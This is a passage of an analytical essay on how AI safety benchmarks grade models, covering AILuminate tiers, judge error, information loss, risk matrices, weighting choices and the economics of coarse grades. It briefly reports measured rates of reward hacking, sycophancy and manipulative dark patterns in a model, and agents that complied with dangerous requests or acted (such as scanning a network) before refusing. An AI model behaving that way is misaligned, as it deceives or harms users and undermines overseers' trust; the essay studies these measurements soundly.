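MLCommons intends this, so that the standard rises as small open models get safer. In practice, the old grade expires instead of falling, because each official score belongs to one version of the benchmark. Developers who cite a score from a retired version must declare it "obsolete". Until someone retests the model, a buyer can't know whether it would have kept its tier.

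Moving boundaries have an advantage over fixed ones, which stop distinguishing between models once most models pass them. This is already happening on other tests. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests scored from 0 to 1. If the top tier started at 0.90, most models from those two years would share the top grade.

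But a relative grade is only as demanding as its reference. In the Chinese trial version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, the reference models did so badly that the Good tier for child sexual exploitation runs from 22.8 to 68.4 percent of responses breaking the standard. For weapons it extends to 89.5 percent. On nine of the twelve hazards, three times the reference score is more than 100 percent, so no model could get a Poor even if every response broke the standard. MLCommons labels this version a work in progress and anonymises the scores, but a finished version could have the same problem because the rule sets no limit on how bad the reference may be.

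MLCommons also defines Good inconsistently. One answer in its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, and the next calls it the "minimum acceptable" level. The rule supports only the first description. Calling a rate acceptable requires someone to judge how much harm is tolerable, which can't be determined by a comparison with two small models.

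Fixed boundaries keep the meaning of a grade steady, but they treat close scores just as unevenly. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which grades models on human rights, democracy and related criteria, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79. GPT-5.4 Mini also gets a B for 74, even though it is 5 points behind Opus and Opus is only 2 behind Sonnet. EuroSafeAI calls the data preliminary.

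### Does the judge's error cancel out?

The AILuminate paper identifies the judge as the largest source of error observed. MLCommons designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags acceptable responses. The paper argues that this has little effect on the grades because the reference's score has "the same bias". If both scores are too high, dividing one by the other should remove most of the error.

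The argument is only partly right. Suppose, for example, that the judge misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable responses, and that the true violation rate is 2 percent for the tested model and 1 percent for the reference.

| | True rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 2% | 0.80 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.58% |
| Reference | 1% | 0.80 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.79% |
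| S* | 2.00 (Fair) | 1.44 (Good) |

The tested model violates the standard twice as often as the reference, yet it gets a Good because of the judge's false alarms. These add about one percentage point to both rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1. Missed violations don't change the ratio, since they multiply both rates by 0.8. False alarms can also lower the grade of a very safe model. A model with a true rate of 0.4 percent should get a Very Good, but the judge would report about 1.32 percent, for an S* of 0.74 and a Good.

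The paper's claim therefore holds for missed violations but not for false alarms, and MLCommons accepted more false alarms than missed violations. This matters more when false alarms are common relative to real violations. If the reported reference were 18.7 percent, the same judge would turn a true ratio of 2 into 1.95, which is harmless. But if the judge missed only 5 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 10 percent of acceptable responses, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.47, and the model would again get a Good instead of a Fair.

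For the judge's errors to cancel, it must also make them at the same rate for every model. Suppose the judge in the table wrongly flags 2 percent of one model's acceptable responses, perhaps because of the model's writing style, and 1 percent of the reference's. If both have a true violation rate of 1 percent, the measured rates will be 2.78 percent for the model and 1.79 percent for the reference. That gives an S* of 1.55, so the model gets a Fair even though it is as safe as the reference. MLCommons combines several AI models in its judge partly to avoid favouring any one developer's systems, which should reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

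Nothing cancels out for the top grade, because Excellent depends on S alone. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of acceptable responses, a model that never broke the standard would score 1 percent, ten times the limit. To award an Excellent reliably, MLCommons would need a judge that wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000. No system on its English list has an Excellent, and false alarms may be part of the reason.

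MLCommons also reassures developers that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. More prompts reduce the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but they don't remove a steady rate of false alarms, so the S* in the table would still be 1.44 with 12 million prompts.

A better remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from both scores before dividing, which removes the pull towards 1. In the example, (2.58 − 1) ÷ (1.79 − 1) recovers the true ratio of 2. But if the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.7, so the grade could be either Fair or Poor.

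### One grade despite the error band

The paper uses the judge's error rates to calculate upper and lower limits for a model's score, and reports that this error band can span several grades. The band gets wider as a model's score gets worse. It covers only the judge's errors, not sampling error or run-to-run variation, so the full uncertainty is larger.

MLCommons publishes a single overall grade anyway to help people without technical training make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the benchmark's three chairs, said the aim was a grade "that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". Specialists can look at the twelve hazard grades, though each is based on only a twelfth of the prompts.

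These are good reasons to have a simple grade, and a hospital manager choosing between two models may have little use for an error band. But they don't make the grade any more certain. If the hospital's rule is to buy nothing below a Good, an error band that runs from Good to Fair leaves it unclear whether the model qualifies. The pages that list the grades warn of "significant uncertainty", but the warning is the same for every system, so the manager can't tell whether a given Good is in the middle of its tier or close to a Fair.

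## What one tier leaves out of the full results

A grade would omit much of a test's results even if the test had no sampling error and a perfect judge. A grade of Good covers a range of violation rates, and models with the same rate can fail in different areas and in different ways. How much this matters depends on who reads the grade and what they have to decide.

### Counting the loss in bits

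Information theory measures how much a grade can convey in bits. One bit is what a reader learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. A scale with k tiers conveys at most log₂(k) bits about each model, so the limit for five tiers is

log₂(5) = 2.32 bits

A scale conveys the most information per grade only when the models are divided evenly among its tiers. If pᵢ is the share of models in tier i, a grade conveys an average of −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ) bits. MLCommons' English list has no models rated Excellent, four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, which gives 1.64 bits per grade. S&P's 22-grade scale could convey up to 4.46 bits per grade.

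An official AILuminate test produces 12,000 marks per model. If a model broke the standard independently in 3 percent of its responses, those marks would carry about 2,300 bits of information. The total number of violations carries fewer than 14 bits for any model. The evaluator therefore loses nearly all the information by adding up the violations, before assigning a tier.

This loss is less serious than it sounds, because most of the 2,300 bits record which prompts the model failed by chance, and few buyers need to know that. Counting bits gives equal weight to every distinction, including the many that would never change a decision.

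### Blackwell's theorem

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of evidence by how well people could act on them. He called each source an experiment, meaning anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. In a safety test, the state is how the model will behave and the signal is the set of results. The chance of signal d in state s is σ(d | s).

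Some experiments are only blurred versions of others. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the usual definition. An experiment σ′ is a garbling of σ if someone could produce its signal from σ's signal without looking at the world again:

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ κ(d, d′) × σ(d | s)

Here κ(d, d′) is the chance of turning signal d into signal d′, and the sum is over all d. For a published grade, κ is 1 for the grade the rule assigns to a set of results and 0 for every other grade. A grade calculated from the full results is therefore always a garbling of them.

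*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates Blackwell's theorem that σ′ is a garbling of σ exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever is at stake. A Bayesian decision-maker updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the best expected result.

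The easy half of the theorem is that having the full results can't leave a buyer worse off on average than having only the grade, because the buyer can always work out the grade and act on it alone. The harder half is that if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, there is some decision that somebody would make better with σ′ than with σ. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this half for finite sets.

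Suppose a grader is choosing between two scales. One has boundaries at violation rates of 1, 3, 6 and 10 percent, and the other has only pass and fail, with the boundary at 2 percent. Nobody can work out either grade from the other, so by Blackwell's theorem neither scale is better for everyone. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) points out that many pairs of information sources can't be ranked in Blackwell's sense. A buyer who will accept up to 2 percent should prefer the pass/fail scale, although it conveys at most one bit and the five-tier scale conveys up to 2.32 bits. Extra tiers are sure to be harmless only if the grader makes them by splitting the old ones.

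The theorem applies to one person making a choice with evidence that takes no time, effort or money to use. A manager with only an afternoon and no training in statistics may well choose better with a grade than with 12,000 marks. That is a good reason to publish a grade, but it doesn't justify withholding the marks from people who can use them.

### Buyers with different cut-offs

A buyer who cares only about the violation rate, and whose cut-off is a grade boundary, loses nothing by relying on the grade. If a hospital accepts any model with a rate up to 3 percent, and 3 percent is the highest rate that earns a B, the hospital will make the same choice from the letter as from the exact rate.

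Other buyers do lose something. Suppose B covers rates from 1 to 3 percent, and B models are spread evenly over that range. Each buyer gains $1 million for every percentage point that an adopted model's rate is below the buyer's cut-off, and loses $1 million for every point above it. A buyer who sees only the B has to treat every B model as having the average rate, 2 percent.

| Buyer's cut-off | Choice on seeing a B | Share of B models it gets wrong | Average loss per B model |
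|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reject | 0% | $0 |
| 1.5% | Reject | 25% | $62,500 |
| 2% | Could go either way | 50% | $250,000 |
| 2.5% | Accept | 25% | $62,500 |
| 3% | Accept | 0% | $0 |

The loss is how much less the buyer earns than they would have with the exact rate. If the tier is w points wide and the cut-off is d points from the nearer boundary, the buyer misjudges a fraction d ÷ w of the models and loses d² ÷ 2w points on average. Doubling d therefore quadruples the average loss.

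A grader could serve two of these buyers perfectly by adding boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5 percent, but the buyer whose cut-off falls between them would still have to guess about some models. Every new cut-off needs its own boundary, so with enough different buyers it would be simpler to publish the rate.

### Equal averages across ten hazards

Publishing the exact rate would still hide which hazards a model fails on. Suppose a grader tests two models on ten equally weighted hazards. The even model breaks the standard 1 percent of the time on every hazard. The lopsided model does so 0.1 percent of the time on nine of them and 9.1 percent on the tenth:

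(9 × 0.1 + 9.1) ÷ 10 = 1 percent

Both models have the same overall failure rate, so any scale based only on that rate would give them the same grade. Suppose the tenth hazard is self-harm. For a coding company whose users never raise the subject, the lopsided model fails a tenth as often as the even one. For a counselling service where half the risky requests concern self-harm, the lopsided model would fail 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the even model.

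The lopsided model is the safer choice only if fewer than one in ten of a buyer's risky requests involve self-harm. Weighting the categories equally means assuming that the buyer's users send a mix of requests similar to the test's.

They also assume that all hazards are equally serious. If a self-harm failure did twenty times as much damage as any other failure, the lopsided model would do about six times as much damage as the even one on the test's mix of prompts.

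Grades for each hazard would recover most of what the overall grade loses here. Both models get a Very Good overall under the AILuminate rule, with a reference of 2 percent throughout. The even model also gets a Very Good on every hazard, while the lopsided one gets nine Excellents and a Poor. A counselling service could act on that Poor without seeing the percentages.

Gray Swan keeps the hazards separate by publishing a rate for each benchmark. Its report on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, gives 18.6 percent for reward hacking, 17.0 percent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7 percent for dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users). Readers have to decide how much each rate matters, which is more work than reading a letter grade, but an average of the three would already have a weighting built in.

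### Equal averages over repeated attempts

The average also doesn't show whether failures are spread over all prompts or concentrated in a few. For example, two models can both have a violation rate of 1 percent when one has a 1 percent chance of failing each time someone tries any prompt, and the other always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest.

Now someone picks a prompt at random and keeps trying it.

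| Attempts at the same prompt | Erratic model: chance of at least one failure | Consistent model: chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Someone who makes 100 attempts on the erratic model has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. On the consistent model, repeated attempts give the same result as the first. The erratic model is therefore much more dangerous when someone wants one particular thing and keeps asking for it.

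If 100 people each try a different random prompt once, the chance that at least one of them gets a failure is 63 percent with either model. The consistent model could be worse if its failing prompts became public, because anyone could copy one and get a failure every time. But its fault would be easier for the developer to find and fix.

For other models the risk falls somewhere in between. If pᵢ is the chance of failure on prompt i, the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts at a random prompt is

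1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

For a given average failure rate p, the risk of at least one failure in k attempts at one randomly chosen prompt is highest, at 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, when every prompt carries the same risk. It is lowest, at p, when some prompts always fail and the rest never do. An average rate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with a risk of anywhere from 1 to 63 percent over 100 attempts.

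In a December 2026 test, Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 percent of runs, and it complied at least once in five tries on 68.3 percent of the requests. The second figure is near the middle of its possible range. It would have been 44.2 percent if the model had always treated a given request the same way, and about 95 percent if every request had been equally likely to succeed on each try.

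Across all 15 models, compliance rose from about 15 percent per run to 28.8 percent over five tries. A grade based on the 15 percent would understate the risk from a persistent user by almost half. A reader who tried to correct for this by treating the five tries as independent would get 56 percent, which is too high. Calculating the correct figure requires the results for each request.

A pass or fail mark can itself hide what a model did before it refused. 凤凰网 also reports that in 29.5 percent of cases the model eventually refused but had already acted once. If the judge looks only at how a run ends, an agent that scans a stranger's network and then refuses to continue gets the same mark as one that never touches the network.

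### Cox on risk matrices

Safety engineers have long argued about a similar loss in risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity categories a rating, such as Low, Medium or High. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) compared these ratings with the size of the risk, which he took to be likelihood times severity.

Cox found two faults in risk matrices that bear directly on AI grades: a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. He estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

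Both faults appear in a simple matrix. Suppose a grader rates likelihood as low if it is 10 percent or less per year, and severity as low if 100 or fewer people would be harmed. The overall rating is Low if both are low, Medium if one is high, and High if both are high.

| Hazard | Likelihood | People harmed | Expected number harmed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 90 | 8.1 | Low |
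| Second | 20% | 5 | 1 | Medium |
| Third | 11% | 110 | 12.1 | High |
| Fourth | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 | High |

The second hazard is rated higher than the first, even though the first is about eight times as large. The third and fourth have the same rating, even though one is more than 700 times as large as the other.

Cox also constructed a case in which a matrix does worse than a coin toss. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and the hazards all lie on the line where likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity. The matrix rates hazards near the middle of the line Low, and their risks are between 0.125 and about 0.141. It rates hazards towards the ends Medium, and their risks are below 0.125. Every hazard rated Medium therefore has a smaller risk than every hazard rated Low. The case is artificial, but in practice too, the worst events are often the rarest.

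Cox required only that every risk with the top rating be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A matrix that meets this condition can't give its top rating to any event in the lowest likelihood category, however severe, because that category includes events with almost no chance of happening. A grader who wants to rate a very unlikely pandemic High would have to break the condition or start the lowest likelihood category above zero.

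The published replies mostly accepted the mathematics and tried to repair the matrices. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommended logarithmic scales, on which each category covers a constant ratio, such as a factor of ten. This limits the errors, though they can still be large. If every category of likelihood and severity covers a factor of ten, and the rating depends on the sum of the two category numbers, two risks with the same rating can differ by at most a factor of 100, and two risks ranked in the wrong order by at most a factor of ten.

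*Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Duijm, 2015) discusses how the colouring of a matrix relates to the definition of risk and to aversion to major accidents. That aversion weakens one part of Cox's case. If society would rather have a hundred accidents that each kill one person than a single accident that kills a hundred, multiplying likelihood by severity is the wrong standard, and some of the apparent reversals are deliberate. Duijm also proposed replacing the categories that cause the trouble with continuous scales.

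In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that people gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection, a problem that better-placed boundaries can't fix.

An AI safety grade based on a single number, such as AILuminate's overall violation rate, can put unlike models in one tier but can't reverse their order on that number. A grader can reverse the order of models by sorting two or more measurements into categories and then combining the categories, for instance by crossing a capability level with a safeguard level. It is safer to combine the measurements first and then assign the grade.

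### Choosing the weights

A grader who combines measurements must decide how much each one counts. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, shows how much these decisions can change a grade. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced it as a report card with an overall grade from A to F and a sub-rating for each of six "pillars". It covered more than 40 models at launch.

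In June, *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced new weights for a version planned for later that year. The alliance dropped reputation, which had mixed up a developer's track record with a model's behaviour, and added excessive agency, which measures whether a system stays within its assigned scope. The table applies both sets of weights to the scores of an imaginary model.

| Pillar | Imaginary score | Old weight | New weight |
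|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 70 | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | 80 | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | 60 | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 90 | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency | 50 | 0% | 16% |
| **Total** | | **80.5** | **74.0** |

The model's score falls by 6.5 points even though the model hasn't changed. If the cutoff for a B were 80, its grade would drop to a C. Replacing reputation made sense because agents that exceed their instructions are a real danger, but a buyer comparing last year's letter with this year's would conclude that the model had got worse.

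The weights also let strengths make up for almost any weakness. A model that scored 0 for safety, the pillar for harmful-content filters, and 100 for everything else would total 85 under the old weights and 84 under the new ones. An average needs an extra rule to prevent this, such as a minimum score for each pillar.

Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes the new scores as calculated from impact, likelihood and attack success rates. A risk matrix also combines impact and likelihood. Cox's objection would apply if testers sorted these two into a few levels before combining them, but it would be much weaker if they used measured values.

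Artificial Analysis had to decide how to weigh refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones in its safety index. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The index combines the two rates with what the company calls a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. If this is an ordinary arithmetic mean, the formula is

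score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

with w above one half. Suppose a strict model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while a relaxed model scores 90 percent on both. With w at two-thirds, the relaxed model wins by 90 to 89.3. With w at three-quarters, the strict model wins by 91.8 to 90. The order changes at a weight of about 0.69. A model that refused everything would still score 67 or 75, which could look respectable to someone who saw only the total.

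No test can determine the right weight. A company that runs a homework helper for children might reasonably prefer the strict model, and a hospital whose doctors routinely ask about overdoses might prefer the relaxed one. If they had both rates, each could apply its own weight.

The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without a separate safety filter. This is a fair imitation of what a determined attacker would do, but a company planning to run an open model behind a good filter may be safer than the score implies.

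Some evaluators already release enough data for readers to do their own calculations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page gives the results of 81 models on each of 450 prompts. The test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. A researcher can use the results to calculate how often a model refuses harmless prompts or answers unsafe ones, weight the two errors differently, or drop prompts that seem badly written.

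### Average against worst case

An index from September 2026 lets readers switch between two summaries of the same results. It follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes testing 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

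Each model receives every item in several versions. Four make small changes, such as new wording, a more casual or formal tone, a different framing, or a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider. The fifth places the request in an invented workplace, with documents and pressure to finish a task. The average score uses all these versions, while the worst-case score averages the model's lowest result on each item. For both scores, higher means safer.

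Every model scored 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case. The ranking changed much less, with only 5 of the 153 pairs of models swapping places. These four models account for two of those five swaps.

| Model | Small changes | Workplace scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 78.32 | 81.12 | 79.72 | 57.95 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.82 | 75.00 | 77.41 | 59.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.59 | 72.25 | 72.42 | 35.83 |
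| Gemma 4 31B | 78.53 | 66.16 | 72.35 | 50.28 |

GLM 5.2 scores higher than Grok 4.5 on average but lower in the worst case. Both margins are small enough that chance could explain them. GLM's higher average also depends on counting the one workplace scenario as much as the four small changes combined. If all five versions counted equally, the two models would be practically tied, at 78.88 and 78.86.

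The other pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, is harder to dismiss. Their averages are almost the same, but Llama scores more than 14 points lower in the worst case. Llama is a real counterpart to the erratic model, and Gemma to the consistent one. Gemma's low scores tend to fall on the same items whichever version it gets, while Llama's are spread over more items, so someone who keeps rephrasing a request will eventually get a bad response from Llama on many more items. A tier based on the average alone would almost certainly give the two models the same rating.

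The worst case seems the better guide for a system that anonymous attackers can reach, while the average is probably closer to what will happen with an internal tool whose users are cooperative. But a badly rewritten item can determine the worst-case score. A blind rater judged that 17 percent of a sample of rewritten items no longer tested the same harm as the original, and the problem was most common among manipulation items. A model could therefore lose points for responding reasonably to a distorted question.

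Despite its name, the worst-case score is an average over items and benchmarks, so it can hide uneven performance. The dashboard gives Google's models a worst-case score of 60.9 (B-) on weapons of mass destruction. That is the mean of 97.2 (A+) on a benchmark of direct requests for chemical or biological harm and 24.6 (D-) on one of requests for help specific enough to be of practical use. The D- is far more relevant to a reader worried about competent attackers.

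Readers can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c the model's score on a general capability index and w the weight that the reader chooses, the result is

score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

Suppose a capable, well-behaved model has s = 90 and c = 60, and a weak, careless one has s = 60 and c = 20. With w = 0, the capable model scores higher, 90 to 60. With w = 0.5, the weak model scores higher, about 69 to 60. The order changes at roughly w = 0.37. The slider shows how far the grade lets good behaviour excuse dangerous ability, which most graders decide in private.

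Readers may not understand choices even when they can see them. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent.

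## Why graders choose coarse scales and how the graded respond

If the full results would exist anyway, a buyer with time to study them can't lose by having them. But a grader's choice of scale also affects which developers submit their models for testing and whether anyone should believe the grade. Economists have shown that a coarse scale can do better than exact scores in both respects. That is a stronger argument for coarse scales than the usual one that letters are easier to read, which MLCommons gives for its single AILuminate grade.

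### Getting more models tested

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) make the most favourable case for coarse grades in *Coarse Grades*. They find that publishing exact scores is never the best policy, even for a grader whose only motive is to inform the public. They assume that the grader measures quality perfectly, that sellers know the quality of their own products, and that applying for a grade is voluntary and always takes the same amount of time and trouble. The public makes its best guess about each product from its grade or, if it has none, from the seller's decision not to apply.

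Suppose the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer wants the public's estimate of its model to be as high as possible, and considers applying for a grade as bad as losing 40 points of that estimate. If the grader publishes exact scores, only developers with models above 80 apply. The public then estimates ungraded models at 40, the average of 0 to 80, so a developer whose model would score 70 ends up with 70 − 40 = 30 if it applies and 40 if it doesn't.

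If the grader instead gives every model above 50 the same pass, a pass is worth 75 and having no grade is worth 25. The difference of 50 exceeds the cost, so every developer with a model above 50 applies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scale, which combines a plain pass for middling products with exact scores for the best. In this example, it would give a pass to models between 40 and 80.

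| Scale | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No grades | Nobody | 28.9 points |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 20.7 points |
| Pass or fail, boundary at 50 | Top 50% | 14.4 points |
| Honors: pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | Top 60% | 10.3 points |

The grader wants to minimise the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Exact scores do badly because most developers don't apply. If applying cost only 10 points, the top 80 percent would apply for exact scores, and the typical error would fall to 2.6 points, below the 14.4 for pass or fail. The honors scale would still be slightly better, at 1.3. In this example, pass or fail beats exact scores only if applying costs more than about 31 points.

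Harbaugh and Rasmusen's 2014 version of *Coarse Grades* shows that using several letter grades can be the best choice when the public already expects more of some sellers than of others. A famous developer might gain nothing from a B that would help an obscure one a great deal, so a scale with both A and B can persuade both developers to be graded.

Real labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries used exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels in the same data had fine or exact grades. Five mandatory labels is a tiny sample, though, and governments may prefer to make labels mandatory where quality is easy to measure.

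How well the theory applies to AI depends on the kind of test. An evaluator who wants to see unreleased models, training records and internal monitoring needs the developer's consent and a lot of its staff's time, so a coarse grade might well persuade more developers to take part. Evaluators don't need consent to send prompts to a chatbot on public sale, so under the theory they have little reason to hide its exact scores.

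The assumption that sellers know their own quality is weaker, because a developer may not know what another team could get its model to do. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point to other research in which, when sellers are unsure of their quality, it matters whether the public hears about failed applications. An AI grader should therefore probably publish failures as well as passes. They also say their own model doesn't suit tests where one bad result should fail the product, as with hazardous chemicals, so it wouldn't suit a grader who would fail any AI model that helps make nerve gas.

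### Keeping a biased grader believable

Most graders have some reason to please the companies they grade. Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, study a credit rating agency that gives some weight to borrowers, who want high ratings, and some to investors, who want accurate ones. The agency would like to inflate its ratings a little but would rather tell the truth than inflate them a lot. Investors can't check what the agency knows. Under these conditions, investors can believe the agency only if its grades are coarse.

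A simplified example shows how exact scores can become uninformative. Suppose a grader knows a model's true score, from 0 to 100, and wants buyers to believe it is 10 points higher. If the grader publishes exact scores, it will add 10 points. Buyers will learn to subtract 10, which gives the grader a reason to add more, and soon the scores mean nothing.

Now suppose the grader has only two grades, with the boundary at 30. Buyers take the low grade to mean 15 and the high grade to mean 65, the averages of the two tiers. If a model scores 25, the grader would like buyers to believe 35. The low grade leaves their estimate 20 points below that and the high grade puts it 30 points above, so the grader gives the low grade, which is also the honest one. The grader would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the grades are so far apart that it could only exaggerate more than it wants to.

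The smaller the grader's bias, the more grades can be believable. This version allows at most two grades with a bias of 10 points and at most five with a bias of 2 points. A scale with 22 grades, like S&P's, would be believable only if the grader had almost no bias or outsiders could check its work.

This model fits AI evaluators because they depend on developers for access, may want to be invited back, and often base their conclusions on evidence outsiders can't see. But coarse grades are only one remedy for exaggeration. If an evaluator publishes its results item by item and others can repeat the test, it can't safely exaggerate even by 2 points, so this reason for using coarse grades no longer applies.

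*Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024) distinguishes coarse ratings, which are vague but correct on average, from inflated ratings, which are too high on average. A grader can both coarsen and inflate its ratings, and readers who see only the letters will struggle to tell when it has.

### Making developers work harder

Coarse grades can also motivate those being graded. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that students who care mainly about their rank often work hardest when teachers publish letters instead of exact marks. Suppose a strong student gets 80 without studying and 90 with studying, while a weak student gets 60 or 70. With exact marks, the strong student comes first either way and has little reason to study. If marks of 85 and above earn an A and all others earn a B, the strong student has to study to rank above the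 weak one.

The same could be true of an AI developer with a comfortable lead in safety. But developers also care about costs and sales, and a developer's letter grade rises only if an improvement crosses a boundary. If a B covers violation rates from 1 to 3 percent, a developer at 3.2 percent has a strong reason to improve, while one at 2.9 percent has little reason to unless it can get below 1 percent.

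Biswas and colleagues describe another way coarse ratings could encourage effort. In their model, middling companies can make their projects succeed by working hard, but the effort is worthwhile only if they can borrow cheaply. A precise rating reveals that they are middling, which makes loans too expensive, so they don't make the effort and investors won't lend to them. A coarse rating puts them in the same tier as good companies, which lowers their borrowing rate and gives them a reason to work, while the good companies pay slightly more than they should.

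An AI developer with mediocre safeguards might likewise invest in better ones if a shared grade brought it customers. Or it might take the customers and change nothing. According to Biswas and colleagues, if the rating agency's fee is too high, middling companies get the shared rating without making the effort to improve, and society is worse off than with precise ratings.

### A certifier that profits from a vague label

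The coarse scales discussed so far do the public some good, but in Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a coarse scale mainly enriches the certifier. A certifier with no competitors chooses its fee and what to reveal, and in many settings it makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that such a certifier passes all but the very worst products.

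Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If nearly every product passes, buyers learn almost nothing from the label, but they will pay about $50 for a product with it and almost nothing for one without it. The certifier can therefore charge almost every seller nearly $50. If it published exact values instead, its best fee would be $25, and only sellers of products worth more than $50 would pay. That would bring in an average of $12.50 per product, a quarter as much.

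AI evaluation isn't like this today because there are many graders and some don't charge. This could change if a single standards body, funded by developers' fees, issued a label that every buyer demanded.

Competition among graders may not make their grades less coarse. Lizzeri finds that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while Goel and Thakor find that it can make ratings coarser. Studies of real rating agencies also conflict. Biswas and colleagues cite two in which competition made ratings more precise and one in which it made them less precise.

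### Securities built to reach AAA

The theories above mostly treat quality as fixed before grading. In structured finance, bankers could design the product around the grade. An arranger, usually an investment bank, pools many loans and sells claims on them in slices called tranches. The bottom tranches absorb the first losses, so the top tranche loses money only when losses exceed the combined value of the tranches below it.

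Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages, and a rating agency will rate the top tranche AAA if it can survive losses of 18 percent of the pool. The bank could put $25 million of lower tranches beneath it, but the extra safety wouldn't improve the rating. If AAA investors accept 5 percent interest and investors in the lower tranches demand 9 percent, cutting the lower tranches to $18 million moves $7 million into the AAA tranche and saves $280,000 a year, so the bank provides only the protection that an AAA requires. Before 2008, arrangers knew the agencies' methods well enough to try out different amounts of protection before settling on a deal.

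This changes what the letter conveys. Companies that earn an AAA have varying margins of safety, because few arrange their whole business around a rating. Tranches built this way have almost no margin, so a single mistake in the agency's method can affect many of them at once. If losses in the example reached 20 percent, a tranche with $25 million beneath it would lose nothing, while the one with $18 million beneath it would lose $2 million.

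This may help to explain why the five-year default rate from S&P Global Ratings is 3.49 percent for AAA structured issues but 0.34 percent for AAA companies. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the record before 2008. *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?* (Löffler, 2011) reports that investment-grade structured securities defaulted at an average rate of 0.02 percent a year from 1981 to 2006, compared with 0.10 percent for investment-grade companies. In 2008 the structured rate rose to 1.03 percent, about fifty times its average, and the corporate rate rose to 0.41 percent, about four times its average.

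The default rates don't show how much of the damage came from building to just meet a grade's cutoff. Löffler also blames conflicts of interest, calculation errors and risks that the agencies overlooked. But thin margins would have made each of those problems more damaging.

### When a rule depends on a letter

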